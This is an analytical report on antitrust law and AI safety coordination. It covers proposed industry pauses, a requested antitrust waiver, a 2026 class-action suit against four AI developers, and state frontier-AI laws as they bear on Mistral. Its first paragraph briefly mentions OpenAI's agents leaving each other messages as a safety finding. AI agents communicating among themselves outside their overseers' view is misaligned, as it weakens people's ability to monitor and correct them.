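Sharing safety findings is the least risky kind of cooperation under antitrust law. If OpenAI had warned its competitors in May that its agents were leaving each other messages, few if any customers would have been worse off. The risk grows if the companies also exchange prices, release dates or plans for new models, which would help them avoid competing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already available to the public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks fear of antitrust law may have been the reason, though neither company would have wanted to show its main competitor an unreleased model anyway.

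Common tests are also fairly safe under antitrust law. Federal law already applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, so a court would look at what a test did in practice. A shared method for checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon saves work and makes results comparable. It restrains competition if developers agree not to sell models that fail it, or if the founders decide who may take the test and customers will not buy from companies that have not taken it.

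Agreeing on a maximum pace is much riskier, though the risk depends on the design. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work on a type of model after one of them finds a dangerous ability:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This is probably lawful, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause. A court could treat it as a limit on output and find it illegal per se.
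- Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" would fall under the second version if companies agreed on them directly. The Standards Authority could turn them into something like the third. Felstead also points out that firm commitments, notice to competitors, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause work but would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A vague promise to slow down is safer in court, but competitors have less reason to believe it.

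### The waiver Amodei asked for

According to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Amodei thought it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, the companies' discussions. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

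A waiver for "conversations" might not cover the plan. Companies can talk about safety without limiting anyone's output, but to set a common pace they would have to make an agreement and keep to it. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is closer to what the plan needs than a narrow waiver for conversations.

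The idea predated September. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that, before Amodei published his essay, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that year's defence bill. Felstead had suggested several other options in March. One was to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Another was to copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

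| Proposal | Who would act | What it would protect | Would it cover a common pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiver | US government | "Certain kinds of safety conversations" | Unclear |
| Amended research law | Congress | Joint research, and pauses tied to a specific danger | Yes, for a limited time and subject to review |
| Exemption like the cybersecurity law | Congress | Sharing information about risks from frontier models | No |
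| New guidelines | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Safety research in good faith | They could say when the rule of reason should apply |
| Business review | Justice Department | One plan that companies submit in advance | Only if officials approved that plan |

The amended research law best fits Amodei's aim of preventing harm. A pause would need a stated trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability, and would end. The law would not suit a slowdown of all frontier AI development, which has no single trigger and might last for years.

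Guidelines and reviews would be quicker, but the September lawsuit exposed a weakness in them. Federal officials can say that they do not intend to sue, but they cannot promise the same for state attorneys general or for customers, who can claim triple damages. A company that wanted protection from all of them would need an exemption from Congress.

### Preventing a race or sheltering a cartel

The case for an exemption is strongest where the law discourages harmless cooperation. A company's lawyers may advise against a joint safety test that a court would probably allow, because establishing that it is legal could take years and a lot of money. A narrow exemption removes that fear while keeping the ban on price fixing. It could also let developers jointly make promises that would be foolish for any of them to make alone.

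Some evidence suggests that the fear is exaggerated. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, and the three companies were already planning their standards body. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agreed that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Miller practises at V&E, a law firm that may benefit from this view, because companies that rely on existing law need more legal advice than companies with an exemption.

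The case against the exemption starts with the difficulty of telling a safety agreement from a cartel. Both limit what companies produce, and both need a way to detect cheating. Companies in a cartel can also sincerely believe that their product is dangerous. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". That overstates the evidence, since a company planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to publish an essay asking for permission. But an exemption protects every company that meets its terms, including those that join later for worse reasons.

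The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many of those wanted guidance from the authorities. One wrote that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that competition officials should weigh safety against competition, since they lack the expertise and the engineers' case may forbid it. A third preferred regulation in advance because the major developers had shown that they were not motivated by safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so readers cannot tell which experts advise AI companies. Felstead has a different interest, as a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, but also opposes a general exemption.

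On 15 September, the day of Mistral's statement, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests overlap, since a company that expected a law on pacing would not need an exemption for long. They are compatible if the exemption is a stopgap, and an expiry date would be a good test of that. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance on cooperation. In December 2024 he voted against withdrawing the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by June 2026 the two federal antitrust authorities were asking the public about new ones.

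In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. This resembles Mistral's accusation, but the administration had its own reasons for saying so. Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". His administration did not want a slowdown, so it would have opposed the exemption even if it had been harmless to competition.

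An American waiver would also have no force in Europe, where the companies do a lot of business. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The companies would have to show that customers gained from a slower pace, and the European Commission could disagree with the US government.

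### Would coordination exclude rivals?

Mistral would gain if its competitors agreed to slow down without it. Such an agreement alone would not exclude it from the market, but cooperation on safety could lead to that in at least three ways.

The first is a standard that outsiders cannot meet. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code, saying that it gave off poisonous fumes in a fire. They filled the meeting of the private association that wrote the code with new members who voted their way, and won narrowly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this could violate antitrust law, even though many governments later adopted the code. Developers of closed models could similarly exclude open-weight models through a standard that requires every developer to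 be able to recall a model. They might sincerely think this necessary, as the steel makers may have.

Members could also share valuable knowledge only with each other. For example, methods for making a model follow instructions improve both its safety and its quality as a product. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes sharing computing power, which could support smaller developers, but only if the larger companies let them join.

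The third way is a joint defence against copying. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* proposes clearer antitrust rules so that American companies can work together against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The proposal targets Chinese developers, because distillation helps them stay only months behind the American companies. It has a serious security purpose, since a copied model could give criminals advanced hacking abilities. It would also protect the leaders' position, and it would hold followers back more directly than any other kind of cooperation suggested.

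None of this shows that the companies had excluded Mistral. They had not yet launched the Standards Authority, although their reported plan to leave many open developers out of the first assessments gives the worry some basis. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by attaching conditions to an exemption, such as requiring the companies to publish findings that would not help an attacker and to admit any developer whose models reach a stated level of ability. Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" is compatible with such conditions but does not by itself include them.

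### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four customers sued on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers across the country, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their single claim is that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their models more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order to end the agreement.

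The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they also allege earlier coordination. In July, senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and the plaintiffs say a working group met regularly after that. However, the statement asked the government to support a global slowdown, which is quite different from making a private deal.

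Agreeing with an essay may not count as an agreement under antitrust law. Musk wrote only that Amodei was right. Altman's one firm commitment was to admit outside evaluators, which did not limit OpenAI's pace. Nobody named a speed or a date. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that competitors do not violate Section 1 merely by watching each other and behaving alike, and the companies could argue that they had only expressed the same opinion. The working group is better evidence of an agreement because its members met, but the talks that OpenAI confirmed included only three of the four defendants. SpaceXAI was not among them, so the case against it looks the weakest.

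*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely heavily on the waiver request. Amodei had written that certain conversations would need a waiver, none existed, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait. The plaintiffs take this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead deliberately. But a careful company would also ask permission before doing something that might be illegal, and Altman may have meant work on safety standards, which needs no waiver. If courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt, companies would stop making them.

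The plaintiffs must also show a loss. Subscription prices had not risen, so they argue that customers would pay the same for less improvement. Suppose a year from now a subscription would be worth $20 a month with full competition but only $18 with the agreement. A customer who still pays $20 loses $2 a month, which the court would triple to $6, or $60 million a month for ten million subscribers. The plaintiffs concede that the effect had not yet reached the products on sale, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then, so damages will be hard to prove unless the slowdown becomes visible.

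The lawsuit gives Mistral less support than it might seem to. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety. They complain that the leading companies are making their own products worse, which would help Mistral sell its models. They accept that each company is free to slow down by itself, and that all of them are free to do what Mistral objected to, which is to ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

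By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had filed a response. OpenAI's was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court had not certified a class, which it must do before the plaintiffs can represent other subscribers, and had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. Even if the plaintiffs win, the companies could still seek the same limits through legislation, which Mistral would have to oppose by lobbying rather than rely on antitrust law.

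## Who would bear the cost of the proposed rules

By September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier developers with Anthropic's support, and Anthropic had proposed stricter national rules in June. The state laws and the proposal all exempt small companies from their main duties. Mistral was probably exempt when it made its accusation, but it was growing so fast that Anthropic's rules, if Congress adopted them, might apply to it as early as 2027.

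### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, meaning that developers should publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody could say in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten computer security on a national scale, so Amodei called for compulsory testing like that required for aircraft.

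The rules set out in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model, and a general risk report every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted reports, question the company, and publish a review.

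Under options Anthropic offered, a government agency could fine a developer whose models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, or stop it from releasing more of them. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic also suggested limits on these powers, such as making the agency go to court.

Some details favour smaller companies. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and a common industry fund might pay the evaluators. At least one detail favours the leading companies, because developers would get a channel for warning the government and each other about distillation, a technique that followers have more reason to use than leaders do.

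### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws and the model for the others. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

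A company that trains a frontier model but earns less has much lighter duties. It must publish a few basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that their models might also become dangerous and require another law.

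New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the final wording, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register every two years and pay a "pro rata" share of the state's cost of running the scheme, but the Act doesn't specify what the share is proportional to. If it is proportional to revenue, a company like Mistral would pay very little, but if every developer paid the same amount, the fee would be about a hundred times larger relative to revenue for Mistral than for Anthropic.

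An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used computing power to decide which developers were large. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The revenue test helps young companies, which often spend heavily on computing before they earn much, while the lower fines mainly help companies that are already large.

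Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the law requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, and neither of the other two states requires them.

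The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), in a version from May, has the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, which is not the same as checking that its models are safe. Each developer writes its own framework, so a small developer can keep its framework simple and have a cheaper audit.

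Anthropic had some influence on these provisions. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Every large developer would benefit from those changes, and none of them obviously hurts a competitor, though Mistral could still call this incumbents writing the rules.

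| | Anthropic's proposal | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Size test for the main duties | $500m AI revenue or $1bn AI research spending | $500m revenue | $500m revenue | $500m revenue |
| Compulsory outside review | Regular evaluation | None | None | Annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
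| Maximum fine | Rises with revenue | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | No | No | No |

The Illinois fines come from Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a government technology supplier.

### Would the rules apply to Mistral?

Mensch said in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was above $400 million. It had been $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). Mistral's 2025 revenue was therefore below $500 million, so it was not a large developer under California's law in September 2026.

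That will probably change in 2027. In April, Mistral forecast that it would be earning $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). If its sales grew steadily from February's level to that amount, they would total about $650 million for 2026. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe* gives a more ambitious target of €1 billion, or $1.17 billion. Mistral would pass the revenue test with either figure, or even with half of the €1 billion target.

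Compute is harder to establish, but a rough estimate is possible for Mistral Large 3, which came out in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* states that the company trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Such a chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might use 40% of that. Together the chips would manage

3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second,

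or about 10^23 a day. At that rate Mistral would reach 10^25 operations in about 100 days and 10^26 in more than two and a half years.

The model's size also indicates that Large 3 was almost certainly not a frontier model under the state laws, though it may have been close to Anthropic's lower threshold. Large 3 uses only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token of training data. To reach 10^26 operations, Mistral would have needed about 400 trillion tokens, when developers typically use tens of trillions.

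Its successor, Large 4, came out in October and may or may not have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March to install 13,800 newer Nvidia chips near Paris. If each is two and a half times as fast as an H200, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve weeks. Mistral also raised €3 billion in September, partly to buy more computing power for training, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. If Mistral has not yet used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, it probably will soon.

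Mistral would come under Anthropic's proposal sooner than under the main duties in the state laws, because Anthropic's compute threshold, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower. The European Union's AI Act already uses the same number to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, which suggests that Anthropic did not choose it to include competitors that trail it. Anthropic also needed a lower threshold to include itself, since it had trained most of its own 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to its December disclosure.

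### What a fixed cost does near the threshold

Suppose that complying with a law costs every large developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. The figure is invented. A law with a threshold of $500 million in revenue would have these effects:

| Annual revenue | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |
| $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
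| Just over $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Just under $500 million | Nothing | 0% |

The companies at the bottom of the table gain an advantage over everyone else, and those just above the threshold bear the heaviest burden. A company that earns 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales would need $50 million of extra sales to make up the $10 million. It would be better off with revenue of $499 million than with revenue between $500 million and about $550 million. Mistral, at its forecast revenue of about $650 million, would pay 1.5% of it. Anthropic, whose revenue by August was running at $65 billion a year, would pay 0.015%.

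This supports Mensch's view that regulation favours big players, at least for companies above the threshold. It is also a simple case of raising rivals' costs, especially because the leaders already do much of what the state laws require. The California and New York legislatures both wrote that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Both states also let a developer meet the reporting requirement for a new model in the document it would publish with the model anyway. The extra cost to Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore be well below $10 million, while a newcomer has to set all of this up from scratch.

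A compliance cost of 1.5% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company can compete at the frontier. The cost of chips and researchers keeps out far more companies than the cost of a safety report. The hypothetical bill of $10 million a year would add 1% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, and the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September would cover it for more than 300 years.

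There are few good figures for the real cost, partly because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. Mistral's five compliance employees give some indication, although they worked mostly on European rules. If each cost €150,000 a year, together they would cost €750,000, far less than the $10 million assumed in the example. An outside evaluation might add several hundred thousand dollars, judging by the roughly $400,000 worth of model use in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That assumption therefore looks too high for the duties in the state laws.

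Anthropic's proposal could cost much more, because it would require security strong enough to stop sophisticated thieves and dishonest employees, which five compliance staff cannot provide. An open-weight developer, however, would need to guard each model only until it published the weights.

Developers also pay more when each government requires its own documents. The three state laws are similar enough that one framework could probably satisfy all of them, and each lets a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if the state approves that rule. OpenAI's plan to replace the state laws with a federal one would save large companies money, but it would save Mistral more relative to its revenue.

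Lawmakers could also reduce the jump at the threshold by adding duties in stages. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside organisations would assess only "very large" frontier developers. A company that had just crossed the $500 million line might then have to publish reports but not yet pay for the most expensive reviews.

### The August dispute over whom Anthropic's rules would favour

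A month before Mistral's statement, Amodei had answered much the same accusation from American investors. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the quarrel began when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on the *All In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks repeated his view that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open models.

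Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called the alleged remark "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not directly denied it himself. Baker's evidence was second-hand. Even if Amodei did predict that one company would dominate, that would not show he had designed rules to bring this about.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic worked hard to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing.

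The texts mostly support his claim for companies below the thresholds. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that in July 2025 Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, a fifth of the later figure. The higher threshold exempts more of Anthropic's smaller competitors, whereas a company trying to burden them would want a lower one.

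His claim is weaker for a competitor that is smaller than Anthropic but above the threshold. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED doubted this, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars and a handful of promising start-ups might qualify. For example, three years after its founding, Mistral expected to pass $500 million in revenue.

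The main duties in Anthropic's proposal would apply only to a company that had trained a very large model and had either $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget of $1 billion. Critics sometimes ignore these thresholds. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued that Anthropic could staff a complicated compliance programme and a ten-person start-up could not. A start-up of that size would have the main duties only if it met the thresholds, and it could then afford to hire compliance staff.

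Sacks also objected to the agency itself, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Delay is a fair worry, and it could hurt a company with one important model more than a company with several. But Sacks had supported Hassabis's industry-funded standards body, which would also have tested models before release and could also have caused delays. He seems to have objected mainly to putting the government in charge.

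Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains can follow more cheaply. The comparison is somewhat weak because thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier of AI, so losing one would matter much more.

### Arbitrary thresholds

Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs objects to arbitrary thresholds, with some justification. A developer does not become more dangerous just because its revenue passes $500 million, and a company with little revenue can train a dangerous model. Revenue measures whether a company can afford the paperwork, so it is a good basis for deciding who files reports but not for deciding whose models need testing.

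Mistral makes a similar distinction in its own licensing. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes a licence that lets most companies use the model freely, with exceptions for those with large revenue.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed some of the models with which Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026, even though compute is supposed to measure danger. If Anthropic had trained even one model above the threshold, it would still be a large frontier developer under California's law and would keep its duties as one. But the law requires safety summaries only for frontier models, meaning those above the threshold, so Anthropic could release many of its best models without publishing a summary.

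The error could even favour the leading companies. Suppose a leader has better training methods and reaches some dangerous ability with 8 × 10^25 operations, while a follower needs twice as many, 1.6 × 10^26. The state laws would cover the follower's model but not the leader's. This could happen without anyone planning it, and California's legislature chose the threshold before Anthropic's disclosure. It would still put a company in Mistral's position at a disadvantage.

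Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposed, would cover both models. It would also cover less capable ones, so more would depend on the size tests. Another solution is to define frontier models by what they can do. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act takes this approach, although it would only give the government access for testing, not the power to block a release. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on abilities might eventually make sense.

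A small company would find it hard to plan for duties that depended on what its model can do, because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts but learns the model's capabilities only afterwards. California's law requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify them. The department can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to enact them.

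### Open-weight models and the power to block a release

The state laws are fairly easy for an open-weight developer to comply with. California requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" model weights, so publishing the weights does not violate the rule. Under the May version of the Illinois law, a developer does not become responsible for a new version of its model when an unrelated person modifies it. The person who modified it has duties only if they meet the thresholds themselves. A small company that adapts one of Mistral's models would therefore have no duties under the Illinois law, and Mistral would not be responsible for the adapted version.

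Anthropic's proposal is much harder on open models. Amodei wanted the government to be able to have an unsafe model's release "blocked or reversed". Anthropic can reverse a release by switching off access on its own servers, but Mistral cannot recall an open model.

An open model would also have more trouble passing the assessment. Under the proposal, the agency could act if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model "as deployed", taking its active safeguards into account. If a closed model and an open one can both explain how to make a biological weapon, the closed model's developer can screen every request and refuse the dangerous ones, while anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards. The closed model might therefore pass and the open one fail under the same standard.

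That would put Mistral at a disadvantage, but for a sound reason, since a criminal could do more harm with the open model. A rule that treated the two models alike would have to either ignore this difference or ban the closed model too, despite its safeguards. Whether the rule is too strict depends mostly on where the agency sets the threshold for "significant" risk, which Anthropic did not specify.

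One of the proposed remedies would stop a developer from releasing more large models until it had corrected the violation. If the violation is an open model that thousands of people have copied, the developer can't correct it, and on a strict reading it might never be able to release another large model. Anthropic probably did not intend this, because Amodei wrote in August that he favoured rules that "leave room for open-weights models". Stricter tests before release would help, as long as the law did not later punish a developer who had passed them in good faith.

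Mistral might face such tests before long. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* advertises the model as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, among other uses, and cyberattacks are one of Anthropic's four risks. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. If an evaluator judged a future version too dangerous to publish, Mistral could still sell access to it through its own servers. But it would lose the customers who wanted to run the model on their own computers, and offering that option is much of what distinguishes Mistral from the American companies.

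Some of the cost would also fall on companies that the thresholds don't cover, such as the many small businesses that build products on free open models. Miller argued that suppressing these models would push such businesses into buying access from a company like Anthropic. This argument is stronger than his one about the ten-person start-up's paperwork. The proposal would not affect open models that are already available, or future ones from developers below the thresholds, so it would affect these businesses only if they needed the most capable models. Chinese developers might supply those, unless the United States found a way to apply its rules to these developers too.

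### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about SB 1047

If the leading companies had always wanted strict rules to hold back their competitors, they could have supported SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required documentation and review from the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. It went further than SB 53 in some ways. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

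OpenAI opposed the bill, and one of its executives warned that it might slow progress. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman had told Congress fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". Anthropic also opposed the bill at first. After it was amended, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August 2024 that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Eight Democratic members of Congress warned about the effect on California's economy, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

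OpenAI seems to favor regulation in general but resist it when it becomes specific and expensive. Its record is hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan to burden competitors through regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law drew on state laws that were recent or still pending. OpenAI already had to follow California's and would soon have to follow others, so the plan added little to its obligations.

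Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047 has more than one possible explanation. Amodei wrote in 2026 that he had had "mixed feelings" about the bill because rules written too early tend to miss the real dangers. He had seen this in Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the work. That is a good reason for caution, and it applies even more to a smaller company with fewer people to do the work.

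Compliance had also become much cheaper for Anthropic relative to its size. Its revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so the hypothetical $10 million cost would have fallen from about 0.1% of its annual revenue to 0.015%. Over the same period, its models became far more dangerous if misused. Either change could explain why Amodei changed his mind.

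## Mistral's own lobbying and commercial interests

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Mistral hesitated when a strict law was about to apply to it. In Europe, it opposed rules for AI models in 2023 and asked for a delay in 2025. In 2026 it proposed its own measures, some of which would put American companies at a disadvantage.

### The campaign of 2023

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, written before ChatGPT existed, mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. By 2023 the European Parliament also wanted duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many uses. Mistral, then a few months old, opposed this. Mensch argued that lawmakers should regulate finished products. He compared a model to a programming language, which nobody regulates just because it could be used to write a virus.

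Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it. In June 2023 he and more than 150 European executives signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's version of the law would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. This was close to what Mistral wanted, but the French government may have needed little persuading because it hoped for a national champion. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the law, said that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest, which is similar to the accusation Mistral later made against others.

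The exemption would also have covered OpenAI and Google, so it would not have given Mistral an advantage over them. The burden would have fallen on companies, many of them small and European, that build products on other people's models. They would have been responsible for a component whose maker had no obligation to give them information.

The compromise of December 2023 imposed some duties on every maker of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on those whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed that level, but no Mistral model had. Mistral therefore lost the argument about principle, but the threshold spared it the stricter duties for the time being. In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard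 for months that lighter rules would help Europe become independent of American companies.

### "Workable", but better later

In March 2025 Mensch said that the EU's AI Act had been premature and too focused on technology but was "in a workable state", and that Europe's fragmented market was a bigger problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*).

Four months later Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies in asking the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused. About a week after the request, Mistral said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with those duties.

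These positions can be reconciled, since a company can think a law workable and still want more time. The code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, which left developers about three weeks to study it before the duties began on 2 August. Meta refused to sign, so signing was a real choice. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, so signing does not distinguish Mistral from the companies it later accused.

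The requested delay would have helped Mistral's American competitors as much as Mistral, and probably more, because their models were already well above the stricter threshold. Up to this point, Mistral's record on the AI Act is one of trying to avoid costs, with little evidence that it tried to burden anyone else.

### What the AI Act requires of Mistral

Mistral must document its models, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

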